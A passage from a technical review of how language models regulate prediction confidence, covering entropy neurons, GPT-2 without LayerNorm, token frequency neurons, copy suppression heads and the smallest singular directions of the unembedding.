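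An example shows how scaling down the logits can lower the average loss. Suppose only two tokens are plausible and their logits differ by 6, so the model gives the favourite a probability of 99.75%. Multiplying the logits by 10/17 reduces the gap to 3.53 and the favourite's probability to about 97%. This raises the loss by 0.026 when the favourite is correct and lowers it by 2.44 when the favourite is wrong, so the average loss falls if the favourite is wrong more than about 1.1% of the time.

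The model would not need a neuron to make a fixed correction, since $\gamma$ can supply it. Replacing the neuron's activation with its average removes only its variation between contexts, so the measured effects come from adjustments that depend on the context.

### Differences between models

Stolfo and colleagues repeated the analysis in GPT-2 Medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2 and Gemma 2B, this time treating the bottom 1% of singular directions as the null space. Every model had some neurons that wrote mostly to this space. About 80% of these neurons' effect passed through the divisor in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% did in Pythia and Gemma.

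In Pythia and Gemma, most of the change in loss remains when the divisor is fixed, so it must come from the neurons' direct contribution to the logits. Calling them entropy neurons is reasonable if the term means that they write mainly to the null space, but it would be misleading to conclude that they only rescale the logits. Gemma 2B is a first-generation Gemma model, so the soft-capping in Gemma 2 cannot explain its lower figure. Stolfo and colleagues suggested that differences in architecture and training might be responsible, but they tested this only with the dropout comparison.

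The results for larger models are mixed. LLaMA2 7B, the largest model in the study, has one of the strongest effects, so size alone does not weaken the mechanism. Within the GPT-2 family, however, later work found a much weaker effect in the largest model, GPT-2 XL.

### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

If entropy neurons act through the divisor, they should stop working once it no longer depends on the input. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) made the divisor constant in every LayerNorm of all four sizes of GPT-2, replacing the standard deviation with its average over many tokens. Removing every LayerNorm at once ruined the model, so they removed them one by one during a short period of further training, starting with those before the MLPs and ending with the final normalization.

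Further training can itself change a model's confidence, so they also trained a control copy of each model on the same data for the same number of steps but kept its LayerNorms.

The models did well without LayerNorm. On a filtered collection of varied texts, GPT-2 Medium had a loss of 2.539 originally, 2.572 after the control training and 2.635 without LayerNorm. Removing LayerNorm also makes direct logit attribution exact, because it no longer requires treating a changing divisor as constant.

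Baroni and colleagues ranked the neurons in the last MLP by the size of their output weights divided by LogitVar, and replaced the activations of the top three in GPT-2 Medium with their averages. Each replacement increased the loss in the original model but made no difference in the model without LayerNorm. Replacing all three together lowered the original model's entropy by just over 3% and changed its loss by only 0.1%, while the model without LayerNorm showed no measurable change in either.

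With a constant divisor, a vector in an exact null space cannot affect the logits, so it follows without any experiment that a neuron writing such a vector will stop working. The experiment adds evidence that these particular neurons have no other important route to the output in GPT-2 Medium. But their effect was also much weaker in the control, a copy that kept LayerNorm, so further training accounts for part of the decline. Baroni and colleagues saw a slightly smaller null space in the retrained models and suggested this as a possible reason.

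The neurons' weights hardly reflected the loss of function. The same neurons stood out in the original, control and LayerNorm-free models, with large weights, a low LogitVar and output mainly in the null space. This isn't surprising after so little training. With the usual form of weight decay and the settings for GPT-2 Medium, 500 steps would shrink a weight by at most about 0.3%. A search based on weights alone can therefore pick out neurons that no longer do anything, so an ablation is needed to confirm that they work.

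### Whether the missing neurons explain the overconfidence

Without LayerNorm, GPT-2 Medium became more confident and less well calibrated. Its mean entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its expected calibration error rose by a factor of about 1.8, from what is presumably 0.019 to 0.034. Baroni and colleagues print the original model's error as 0.0019, but that falls outside their confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020.

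Disabling the entropy neurons may explain some of the increase in confidence, since these neurons make GPT-2 Medium less confident. Baroni and colleagues warned against attributing all of it to them, because they thought the increase was large enough to suggest other causes. Their figures support this. Ablating the top three neurons lowered the entropy by a little over 3%, whereas removing LayerNorm lowered it by 11.5%, from 2.86 to 2.53. If the effects are comparable, those three neurons explain only about a quarter of the drop. Weaker entropy neurons could explain some of the rest, but so could the further training, because the 11.5% drop is measured against the original model and not the control.

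When Baroni and colleagues ablated the top three neurons in the GPT-2 Small control model, its entropy matched that of the model without LayerNorm, at about 2.785, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06, or 2%. They concluded that the overconfidence must involve more complex mechanisms than the loss of these neurons.

The matching entropies suggest that disabling a few neurons can reproduce the average change in confidence in GPT-2 Small. But two models with the same average entropy can be confident in different contexts, or one can rank the tokens less well. We cannot tell from the difference in loss which of these is responsible.

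The results for GPT-2 XL are harder to reconcile with a simple account:

| GPT-2 XL | Loss | Entropy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.542 | 2.396 | 0.022 |
| Control with LayerNorm | 2.540 | 2.358 | 0.022 |
| Without LayerNorm | 2.568 | 2.381 | 0.025 |

The model without LayerNorm has lower entropy than the original, but the control's entropy is even lower, so further training is enough to explain the increase in confidence here. Compared with the control, removing LayerNorm raised entropy slightly and made calibration only a little worse.

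The entropy neurons also behave differently in this model. A post about the project, also titled *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, reports that the top three neurons have about a tenth of the effect they have in GPT-2 Small, and that they increase confidence instead of reducing it. The paper's appendix states the opposite, that ablating them made GPT-2 XL more confident. But ablation also makes the smaller models more confident, and the appendix presents GPT-2 XL as an exception, so the post is probably right. The researchers suggest that the effect may be weaker because the null space is less clearly defined, since the singular values decline more gradually in the larger models.

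Removing LayerNorm also does more than disable entropy neurons. Every component that writes to the residual stream can change the stream's length, so a constant divisor removes the influence of all these components on the scale. Baroni and colleagues also removed the normalizations inside the network, so attention heads and MLPs received inputs that varied more in size. They suggested that this might impair other contributions to the model's uncertainty.

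Replacing normalization's divisor with a constant also removes a limit on the logits. The final normalization bounds the length of its output, so no token's logit can grow indefinitely as the residual stream gets longer. Without this limit, GPT-2 XL failed on three of 10,000 text samples, with losses as high as 5 million on single tokens. These samples contained tokens, such as tabs and form feeds, that did not occur in the fine-tuning text. The failures raised the average loss over the whole collection from 2.44 to 130.2, although the median rose only from 1.01 to 1.09. They occurred because the whole mechanism that limits the scale was missing, whereas an entropy neuron only makes fine adjustments to the scale.

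Training without a final normalization can also increase the logits' scale. As the derivative of the loss in the previous section shows, scaling up the logits reduces the loss whenever the correct token's logit is above the model's average. Lengthening the residual stream scales up the logits only when there is no final normalization. *Gated Removal of Normalization in Transformers Enables Stable Training and Efficient Inference* (2026) calls the resulting problem "logit chasing" and shows that an extra loss term can restrain it by pulling the stream towards a fixed size.

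Baroni and colleagues also used an additional loss term, but theirs pulled each position towards the current average size. This discouraged differences between positions but did not stop them all from growing together. Logit chasing might therefore have contributed to the overconfidence, although they did not test for it. On the training text, excessive growth would eventually raise the loss on wrong predictions, and training would correct it, so the problem would be more likely to persist on unfamiliar text.

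To narrow down the causes, one could fix the final divisor in the original GPT-2 Medium without further training, leaving the other normalizations in place. The resulting change in entropy would measure how much the model relies on the length of the final state to adjust its confidence. Ablating the entropy neurons beforehand would show how much of that adjustment comes from them.

The paper's conclusions became more cautious between versions. The 2025 abstract concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The 2026 ICLR version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, says only that these models can perform comparably without LayerNorm at inference. In their conference slides, Baroni, Khara and colleagues still listed the cause of the overconfidence as future work.

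## Mechanisms that change the choice and the confidence together

Entropy neurons come close to pure scaling because they write mostly to directions that the unembedding barely amplifies. Most other components write to directions that do reach the logits, and some of these also make the model more or less confident. Suppose a component adds a small vector $\delta$ to the logits $z$. The entropy is $\log Z - \mathbb{E}_p[z]$. To first order, the addition raises $\log Z$ by $\mathbb{E}_p[\delta]$ and raises $\mathbb{E}_p[z]$ by $\mathbb{E}_p[\delta] + \mathrm{Cov}_p(z,\delta)$, so

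$$dH = -\,\mathrm{Cov}_p(z,\delta)$$

where the covariance weights each token by its probability. If $\delta$ is a small multiple of $z$, this reduces to the earlier formula for scaling. Any other centred $\delta$ turns the direction $u$, yet it still raises the entropy whenever it tends to lower the likelier tokens relative to the less likely ones. Unlike scaling down, adding a fixed $\delta$ can raise the entropy in one context and lower it in another.

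### Token frequency neurons

A model that had no information about the context would do best to predict every token with its overall frequency. Stolfo and colleagues found that the output of Pythia 410M tends to be closer to these frequencies when it has higher entropy, meaning it is less certain. They counted token frequencies in the Pile, the public corpus on which Pythia was trained, and compared them with the model's output using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_i f_i \log(f_i/p_i)$, which is zero when the output $p$ equals the frequencies $f$ and grows as the two diverge.

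They then looked for neurons that move the output along a frequency direction in the space of logits:

$$v_i = \log f_i - \frac{1}{V}\sum_{j=1}^{V} \log f_j$$

Here $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. Adding $c\,v$ to the logits multiplies each token's probability by $f_i^c$ before the softmax renormalizes, so a positive $c$ favours common tokens and a negative $c$ favours rare ones. The table applies this to the logits 4, 3 and 1 under two assumptions about how common the tokens are.

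| Overall frequencies | Change to the logits | First token | Second token | Third token | Entropy | $s$ | Turn of $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | none | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% | 0.71 | 2.16 | – |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | $-0.5\,v$ | 60.9% | 31.7% | 7.4% | 0.86 | 1.52 | 1° |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | $+1\,v$ | 41.6% | 45.9% | 12.4% | 0.98 | 1.03 | 23° |

Both changes raise the entropy and shorten the logit vector. In the last row the first token is rare, so promoting common tokens also makes the second token the most likely. In the middle row the direction hardly turns, because the logit vector is already almost parallel to the token frequencies. If they were exactly parallel, moving along $v$ would be pure scaling. Otherwise, a token frequency neuron changes both $s$ and $u$, and no softmax temperature can reproduce its effect.

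To find such neurons, Stolfo and colleagues adapted the ablation test they had used for entropy neurons. Where ablating a neuron changed the logits from $\ell$ to $\ell^{-i}$, they restored the original amount of the frequency direction:

$$\tilde{\ell}^{-i} = \ell^{-i} + \frac{\ell\cdot v - \ell^{-i}\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v$$

The remaining change in loss is the part of the neuron's effect that does not go through $v$. For the strongest token frequency neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B, restoring the frequency component removed about 60% of the effect. The GPT-2 figure uses token frequencies from a sample of OpenWebText, an open recreation of GPT-2's training data, which OpenAI never released. In Pythia 1B, these token frequency neurons moved the output relative to the frequency distribution about as much as the entropy neurons did, but in GPT-2 Small the entropy neurons moved it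 considerably more.

A neuron that halves all the logits also halves their component along the frequency direction $v$, so restoring that component would undo part of a pure scaling effect. Even when a large share of a neuron's effect passes through $v$, then, the test can't distinguish scaling the logits from shifting them along $v$. That requires looking at what the neuron writes.

Neuron 417 in the final layer of Pythia 410M writes directly to the logits. When it is more active, the output moves closer to the token frequency distribution and the entropy rises, which increases the loss on tokens the model would have got right. Its output weights suppress common tokens and promote rare ones, the opposite of what one would expect. Stolfo and colleagues concluded that the model, on average, favours common tokens more than their frequencies warrant, so moving towards the frequencies means reducing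 that preference. In the middle row of the table, for example, the first token starts at 70.5% although its overall frequency is 60%, and subtracting half of $v$ brings it to 60.9%.

The same neuron has the opposite effect on repeated text. When Stolfo and colleagues fed the model 100-token passages twice in a row, the neuron became more active during the repeat, and capping its activation at the average raised the entropy, so the neuron was making the model more confident. It lowered the loss on tokens the model predicted well and raised it on tokens predicted badly, the reverse of what entropy neuron 2378 does in GPT-2 Small. The covariance formula may explain this, although Stolfo and colleagues did not test the explanation. In a repeated passage, the most likely continuation is often a rare word, such as a name, so suppressing common alternatives makes the prediction more confident.

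### Copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies L10H7, an attention head in GPT-2 Small that lowers one token's logit at a time. Counting from zero, it is head 7 in layer 10, the second-to-last layer. In the paper's opening example, "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again because it has just occurred. L10H7 attends back to "love" and writes to the residual stream against that token's unembedding vector, which lowers the logit of "love" and leaves more probability for "war".

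The head can do this because its query responds to the token that the residual stream currently predicts. An attention head compares a query, computed at the current position, with keys computed at earlier positions, and attends where the two match. McDougall and colleagues checked L10H7's matching from the weights, using each token's unembedding vector as the query and a processed embedding of each token as the key. For 95.72% of tokens, the strongest match was the token itself. They also computed what the head writes when it attends to each token, and for 84.70% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell the most.

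A calculation from the weights might not describe the head's behaviour on real text, so they also ran an ablation on OpenWebText that removed everything the head does except this mechanism. They kept the head's output only for the 5% of context tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of that output that lowered the attended token's own logit. They used KL divergence to measure how far this ablation moved the model's output distribution, and compared that with the shift when they replaced the head's entire direct effect with its average. The ablated head preserved 76.9% of the effect, and 88.1% in the 1% of cases where the head mattered most.

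Whether copy suppression only lowers confidence in the top token or changes which token is on top depends on how far the suppressed token's logit is above the next highest. In the table, a head lowers only the first of the three logits.

| Reduction of the first logit | First token | Second token | Third token | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 59.2% | 35.9% | 4.9% | 0.83 |
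| 1.5 | 34.8% | 57.4% | 7.8% | 0.88 |
| 3 | 10.7% | 78.7% | 10.7% | 0.67 |

The first token's logit leads by 1. Reducing it by 0.5 leaves that token in first place but makes the model less sure of it, which is ordinary hedging. Reducing it by 1.5 puts a different token first. Reducing it by 3 also puts a different token first, and makes the model more confident in that token than it originally was in the first one. By the covariance formula, lowering a token's logit raises the entropy while that logit is above the average logit under the model's own distribution, and lowers the entropy once it is below that average.

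Even the smallest of these reductions differs from scaling. The odds of the second token against the third stay at 7.4 in every row, whereas a higher temperature would bring them closer to even. A reduction of 0.5 also turns $u$ by about 8 degrees. Copy suppression therefore changes both $s$ and $u$, even when the top token stays the same.

In the IOI circuit, the negative heads suppress the correct name in this way, but not strongly enough to change the model's top prediction. On ordinary text, the suppressed token is often a mistake. In a sentence about Adobe users who "picked easy-to-guess Adobe passwords", the head suppresses a second "Adobe" before "passwords". McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of predictions where L10H7 reduced the loss most, which account for half of its benefit, and classed 80% of the sample as copy suppression. A change in the top prediction would be most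 useful in these cases, but neither the loss nor the KL divergence shows whether one occurred.

L10H7 does regulate confidence on average. McDougall and colleagues subtracted each head's direct contribution from the final logits and recomputed the entropy. Most heads lower the entropy, while L10H7 raises it more clearly than any other head, and it also reduces a measure of overconfidence based on the gap between predicted probability and accuracy. (One sentence in their appendix implies the reverse, that removing the head would leave the model underconfident, but this contradicts their own plot.)

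McDougall and colleagues did not conclude that the head exists to regulate confidence. One theory is that it exists for this purpose, because a component that restrains nearly certain predictions can lower the average loss, as an entropy neuron can. Another is that early heads copy words from the context too readily and the negative heads correct them, which also improves calibration. McDougall and colleagues proposed to test these two theories by checking whether the head helps most where the copied token was already close to certain. A third theory is that the head compensates for GPT-2's use of one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, which favours repeating the current token. This can't be the full explanation, because similar heads appear in Pythia models, which have separate matrices.

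In the workshop version, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) also search Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. These models have copy-suppression heads too, but the heads are weaker than those in small models.

Because L10H7 reacts to a prediction, its effect depends on the components that made that prediction. If an ablation stops the Name Mover Heads from predicting "Mary", L10H7 and a second negative head in the last layer suppress "Mary" less, so its logit recovers somewhat. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the compensation after such an ablation to these two heads. They also found that the second head suppresses more when L10H7 suppresses less, so ablating L10H7 alone understates its effect. Copy suppression responds only to confidence in a particular token that already appears in the text, whereas an entropy neuron can respond to confidence in general.

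### Small movements of the logits that decide between candidates

The case for entropy neurons as scaling devices depends on the assumption that a vector in the smallest singular directions of the unembedding hardly affects the choice of token, because it hardly changes the logits. Xu (2026) tested this assumption in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* and found that it often fails.

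After "She poured the milk into the", both "cup" and "glass" are plausible. Raising both logits by 5 leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, but raising one by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 turns an even split into 55% and 45%. A direction that barely changes most tokens' logits could still separate "cup" from "glass".

Xu made this precise with two measures of a change $\delta$ in the centred logits. The logit distance $D = \lVert\delta\rVert^2$ is the squared length of the change. The prediction change $K$ is the KL divergence between the old and new output distributions. For small changes, $K$ is close to the Fisher term $F = \tfrac12\mathrm{Var}_p(\delta)$, half the variance of the logit changes with each token weighted by its probability. Written as sums over pairs of tokens, the two measures differ only in their weights:

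$$D = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{t<t'}(\delta_t-\delta_{t'})^2, \qquad 2F = \sum_{t<t'}p_t\,p_{t'}\,(\delta_t-\delta_{t'})^2$$

The distance weights every pair of tokens equally, and in a vocabulary of 50,000 or more tokens, almost every pair consists of tokens that are very unlikely to come next. The Fisher term depends almost entirely on pairs in which both tokens are plausible. If the model is split evenly between "cup" and "glass", raising one logit by $\varepsilon$ and lowering the other by $\varepsilon$ gives a distance of $D = 2\varepsilon^2$ and a Fisher term of $F = \varepsilon^2/2$. The same change to two very unlikely tokens gives the same $D$ but an $F$ of almost zero.

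For a change along a single singular direction, the singular value multiplies both measures by the same factor, so it cancels in the ratio $F/D$. The ratio is large only if the plausible tokens differ along that direction more than tokens in the vocabulary generally do, however small the singular value is.

### What happens in the bottom 5% of directions

Xu studied seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B, and two Qwen3 models. For each model, Xu sorted the singular directions of the unembedding by singular value and divided them into twenty bands of equal size. Xu then replaced the part of the final state in one band with its average over 512 other documents, which removed only what was specific to the current document. As a control, Xu made the same replacement in random subspaces with equally many dimensions and rescaled each change to the same length.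 Xu kept the divisor of the final normalization at its original value, so the replacement could not act through the normalization, as entropy neurons do. Each model predicted the token after the first 128 tokens of each of 1,024 web documents.

In every model, replacing the bottom band moved the logits less than a random change of equal length did, with a squared distance 0.09 to 0.29 times as large. But on average, the replacement changed the prediction and increased the loss several times as much as the random change did. In the two Qwen3 models, the prediction changed about four times as much.

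Xu calls the ratio $F/D$ for each band, relative to its value for random changes, the consequence spectrum. It stays within about a factor of two of random over most of the bands, rises steeply over the last few, and peaks at the bottom band in all ten models. The spectrum measures effect per unit of logit movement, but the band with the largest singular values usually has a larger total effect. Removing that band raised the loss by 0.96 to 1.75 nats (natural-log units) in nine of the ten models, while removing the bottom band raised it by 0.17 to 1.23 nats across all ten.

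Replacing the bottom band changed the most probable token in 25 to 48% of documents, compared with 10 to 29% for random changes of the same length. Rescaling the logits cannot change which token is most probable. Xu also let the model recompute the divisor, then removed the part of each logit change that was parallel to the original logits and so would only rescale them. The Fisher term still exceeded its random counterpart in every model. The bottom band therefore changes $u$, and it also changes $s$ because it contributes to the length of the final state.

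Xu's explanation is that the leading candidates differ unusually much in the bottom band. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the unembedding vectors of the two most probable tokens, a change in the final state moves their log-odds by its inner product with $w_1 - w_2$. A random direction would have 5% of its squared length in each band, but $w_1 - w_2$ had several times that share in the bottom band. Most of the excess arises because the candidates are common tokens. Pairs that Xu drew according to how often the model predicts them had 7 to 11 times the bottom-band share of pairs drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. The share for the actual leading candidates was a further 29 to 59% higher than for those frequency-matched pairs.

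Between 85 and 99% of the bottom band's excess prediction change involves the top two tokens. The largest part of the excess, 44 to 64%, is probability that moves between this pair and all the other tokens, while 27 to 51% moves within the pair. In eight of the ten models, when the top token changed, the old runner-up replaced it less often than under random changes. Movement between the pair and the other tokens usually changes confidence in the leading candidates, so the band affects the choice and the confidence through the same write.

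### How far the average describes a single prediction

The average hides large differences between documents. Per unit of logit distance, the bottom band had more effect than random changes in 83 to 93% of documents. Its total effect on the prediction was larger in only 47 to 68%, because its changes move the logits so much less. For the loss, the median document showed almost no excess, between −0.13 and 0.02 nats depending on the model, while the tenth of documents with the largest excess supplied 63 to 115% of the total. (A figure above 100% means that the remaining documents had a negative sum.)

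As the explanation predicts, the excess loss appears only in documents where more than 5% of the difference between the two leading candidates lies in the bottom band, and it is larger where the model's prediction has low entropy. The bottom band also has a larger relative effect at low temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, Xu found that it changed the prediction 3.6 to 10.4 times as much as random changes did. At a temperature of 8, where thousands of tokens share the probability, the factor dropped to between 0.09 and 0.30, about the same as the ratio of the logit distances. The effect of a write to these directions on the choice therefore depends on how confident the model already is.

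If the band carries information about the choice, transplanting it from one document to another should shift the recipient's choice towards the donor's. When Xu paired documents at random, the log-odds of the recipient's two candidates did not move selectively towards the donor's. However, a random donor usually gives both candidates a negligible probability, so it has little information to pass on. Xu then used pairs in which the donor's top token was the recipient's runner-up. In nine of the models, the transplant closed a median of 15 to 54% of the gap in log-odds between the two documents, beyond what random transplants of equal length achieved. For Qwen3-8B the estimate was 13%, with an interval that included zero. The donor's top token became the prediction in 48 to 66% of cases, compared with 22 to 40% for the random transplants.

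The transfer is good evidence that the band takes part in the choice, but not that the band is a dedicated mechanism, because the transfer was no larger than expected from the share of $w_1 - w_2$ that lies in the band. The donor documents also differ from the recipients in many ways, and a state assembled from two documents may never occur in normal use.

The result matters for compression, where a common way to shrink a matrix is to discard its smallest singular directions. When Xu discarded the bottom 20% of the unembedding's singular directions without retraining, the loss rose by 0.11 to 1.24 nats more than when the discarded directions were random. Discarding the singular directions with the lowest expected Fisher terms instead raised the loss by 0.07 to 0.28 nats less than random removal did.

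Xu suggests that training may arrange the directions this way. In simplified linear models, the part of the weights that rules out implausible tokens keeps growing during training, while the part that sets the odds among plausible tokens stays finite. That could leave the distinctions between plausible tokens in the directions with small singular values. The measurements are consistent with this explanation for the bottom band, but they don't show that the top directions specialize in ruling out implausible tokens.

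### Earlier results on the same directions

According to Xu, *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) had already filtered the bottom 5% of directions out of the residual stream of LLaMA-2 models, after one layer at a time. Cancedda concluded that the main role of these directions inside the network is to support attention sinks, which are positions, such as the first token of a text, that heads attend to when attending elsewhere would not be useful. But filtering after the final layers, where it could no longer affect attention, also raised the loss more than removing a random subspace of equal dimension. This could be because the state has a larger component in the bottom band, so removing it is a larger change. The states in Xu's models do vary more in that band than its size would suggest, so the main experiment equalizes the lengths.

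*HARP* (Hu and colleagues, 2026), a method for detecting hallucinations, provides contrary evidence. It also removes the bottom 5% of directions by default, and Xu reports that Hu and colleagues found the model's generated tokens kept their top rankings. Joshi and colleagues similarly found that removing small singular values left task accuracy largely unchanged.

Xu repeated HARP's removal in Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models HARP uses, and compared it with random removals of the same length. The original top token stayed first in 47% of documents after HARP's removal and in 68% after the random ones. HARP's removal also changed the prediction 4.3 times as much as the random ones did. The results were mixed in the Qwen3 models, where the removed part makes up 47% or 69% of the squared length of the normalized state, so any removal of that size severely disrupts the prediction. The top token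 stayed first slightly more often after HARP's removal (15 to 16% of documents, against 5 to 13%), but its median rank fell much further, to 37,732 in Qwen3-8B, against 1,110 after random removals.

Xu's prompts and scoring differ from HARP's, so this does not refute the original finding under HARP's test conditions. HARP's developers looked at tokens that the model had generated by always taking the top choice, while Xu used the ends of web passages. The Llama result does show that we can't assume the top token will always survive.

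### Whether the null-space account still holds

At first sight, Xu contradicts Stolfo and colleagues, who treat the smallest singular directions as an effective null space in which a neuron can adjust confidence without much effect on the choice. The two studies differ in ways that matter:

| | Stolfo and colleagues | Xu |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-2 Small and Medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B, LLaMA2 7B | Pythia 70M to 6.9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-1.7B and 8B |
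| Directions | 12 of 768 in GPT-2 Small (1.6%), about 1% in the others | 5% in every model |
| Intervention | Average one neuron's activation | Average everything the state holds in the band |
| Divisor | Fixed in one run, recomputed in another | Fixed, and recomputed as a check |

The width of the subspace is probably the most important difference. In Pythia 410M, which both studies cover, Stolfo and colleagues' 1% comes to about ten directions, while Xu's band has 51. GPT-2 Small's last dozen directions are close to null, but in the models that Xu studied, the singular values decline smoothly into the bottom band, where their root mean square is still 56 to 64% of the average over all directions. The unembedding therefore amplifies that band too strongly for it to be a null space in any useful sense.

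The Qwen3 models contain both kinds of direction. Two or three directions in their bottom bands have singular values near zero and account for around 40% of the squared length of Xu's change. When Xu left them out and compared the remaining change with random changes of the same length, the effect on the prediction rose from about 4 times that of a random change to about 8 times. The nearly null directions had added length but no direct effect on the prediction. If the divisor had been free to change, that length would have scaled the logits, in line with the null-space account.

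The Pythia results are also consistent with this. If Pythia's smallest directions affect the logits of plausible tokens, as Xu describes, a neuron that writes to those directions will also change the logits directly. This would explain at least part of why Pythia's entropy neurons depend less on the divisor than GPT-2 Small's.

Both findings can therefore hold. A vector in a nearly exact null space does little except rescale the logits, and the GPT-2 neurons that stopped working once the divisor was constant behave this way. A vector in the wider band of weakly amplified directions lengthens the final state and also shifts probability among the leading candidates. A small effect on the logits therefore doesn't imply a small effect on the choice. Stolfo and colleagues' fraction $\rho$, the share of a neuron's weights that lies in the smallest directions, relies partly on the assumption that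 it does, and so does LogitVar, which counts every token in the vocabulary equally. In models without a sharp drop in the singular values, a neuron can score well on both measures and still affect the choice between "cup" and "glass".

Xu's ten models do not include GPT-2, where the evidence for pure scaling is strongest. The missing comparison is Xu's replacement in the last 12 directions of GPT-2 Small, once with the divisor fixed and once with it recomputed. The size of the prediction change at equal length would show whether those directions separate confidence from choice. They do if the change is close to zero with the divisor fixed and substantial with it recomputed. The ratio $F/D$ would not be enough to judge the result, because the singular values cancel out of it and it could be high even in almost null directions.

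## Whether the choice and its confidence are computed by separate parts of the network

Entropy neurons act at the end of the network, where they rescale logits that other components have largely determined. This final adjustment of confidence is therefore separate from the choice of token, but the earlier computation may be shared. An entropy neuron's activation depends on earlier layers, and the same attention heads could determine both that activation and the favoured token.

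To show that separate parts of the network compute the choice and the confidence, a researcher needs two interventions on different components, one that changes only the confidence and one that changes only the choice. With the earlier logits of 4, 3 and 1, halving all three changes only the confidence, whereas swapping the first two changes the top token and leaves the entropy at 0.71.

An intervention can change the confidence without changing the choice even when a single signal determines both. Suppose one signal in GPT-2 Small sets the log-odds of "Mary" over "John" at 3.56. Removing half of it leaves 1.78, which lowers the odds from 35 to 1 to about 6 to 1, and "Mary" still wins. Confidence varies continuously, but the winner changes only when the log-odds pass zero, so many partial ablations will affect confidence alone. Showing that separate parts compute the two also requires interventions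 on different components, because reversing this one signal to −3.56 would make "John" the winner at the same odds of 35 to 1.

Much of the evidence that an intervention can change only confidence comes from Stolfo and colleagues, who ablated entropy neurons in LLaMA2 7B. Baroni and colleagues also concluded that entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium work without changing the ranking of tokens. However, they compared entropy with loss, and the average loss can stay almost the same if an ablation corrects some predictions and spoils others.

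### Repeated text in GPT-2 Small

Repeated text is useful in the search for shared computation because a few attention heads account for much of the model's ability to predict it. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A occurs again, an induction head attends from the second A to the earlier B and predicts B.

Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small the same kind of doubled 100-token passages as they gave Pythia 410M. During the repeat, the model's loss and entropy fell, and the activations of four of its six entropy neurons changed substantially. The researchers then capped each neuron's activation at its average from the first 100 tokens. Capping neuron 2378, which raises entropy to limit the loss from confident mistakes, cut the already low entropy by up to 70%. Capping two of the others raised the entropy slightly. In natural passages that repeat a six-token sequence, capping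 neuron 2378 cut the entropy by up to 20%.

To find out what activates the neuron, the researchers disabled individual induction heads by forcing them to attend only to the first token of the sequence, as heads often do when inactive. Disabling the strongest induction head, L5H1, lowered neuron 2378's average activation from about 9 to about 4. Disabling either of the next two heads alone made little difference, but disabling all three brought the activation close to its level before the repeat. Disabling heads in the same layers that do not perform induction had little effect. The heads that select the repeated token therefore also activate the neuron that lowers confidence in the prediction.

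These heads could still carry two signals, one for which token to copy and one for whether the text is repeating. Stolfo and colleagues replaced L5H1's output with its average over the repeated halves, which removes information about the particular token and keeps what the repeats have in common. Neuron 2378's activation fell only from about 9 to about 8, so the neuron responds mostly to the repetition.

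How the heads affect the neurons is less clear. Inserting the heads' average output during the first 100 tokens, before anything had repeated, did not activate the neurons much, so that output is not sufficient on its own. For most of the entropy neurons, the induction heads' direct contribution was often negative, even though disabling the heads lowered the activation. Later components must therefore reverse the sign, most likely the MLPs in layers 8 to 10 and a head in the last layer.

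One entropy neuron, number 2870, does receive a strong direct contribution from induction heads. It is most active at the start of a long repeat, when copying the earlier text could still give the wrong token. For example, a second "Mr." after "Mr. Smith" may introduce someone else. The induction head L5H1 raises this neuron's activation over the first few repeated tokens and lowers it afterwards.

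Capping neuron 2378 changes confidence but should rarely change the choice, because the neuron mainly rescales the logits. Disabling L5H1 removes evidence for the copied token and also alters the neuron that regulates confidence in that token, so it does not show that the choice can be changed without affecting confidence.

### Induction heads in larger models

Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *INTRYGUE*, looked for the same connection in models that answer questions from a supplied text. They selected correct answers with strong induction activity and replaced the outputs of the five strongest induction heads with their averages. Loss and entropy both rose more than when they ablated five random heads. Entropy neurons also became less active. The median change in their activity was negative in all three models, compared with near zero when random heads were ablated.

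Ablating 30 entropy neurons lowered the entropy, while ablating 50 random neurons hardly changed it. The researchers chose the entropy neurons by low LogitVar alone and did not fix the normalization divisor, so some may act on the logits directly. They also did not measure how often the answer changed.

Induction heads therefore lower the entropy by supporting the copied answer, but also raise it by activating entropy neurons. Ablating the heads raised the entropy overall, so their support for the answer has the larger effect.

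This makes entropy a less reliable warning of a wrong answer. Kuleshova and colleagues multiplied each response's entropy by a measure of how inactive the induction heads were, which lowers the score when the model is copying. On one question-answering benchmark with Llama 2 7B, the chance that an unsupported response scored higher than a supported one rose from 65% to 72%.

### Entropy neurons that change the answer

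The case that entropy neurons control only confidence is weaker when the model has to choose between its memory and its context. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, used prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". A model can answer "France" from memory, copy "Italy", or give another answer. The models always output the most probable token, so rescaling the logits could not change an answer.

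In Phi-1.5, the researchers replaced the activations of 12 entropy neurons with their averages and compared the results with ablating 100 random sets of the same size. Of the answers that had matched neither memory nor context, 2.5% switched to the context's answer, compared with 0.3% after random ablations. Only 0.4% of memorized answers switched to the context's answer, compared with 0.2% after random ablations. The paper's examples, such as Phi-1.5 changing Kentucky's official language from "English" to "Japanese", are of these rarer switches from memorized answers.

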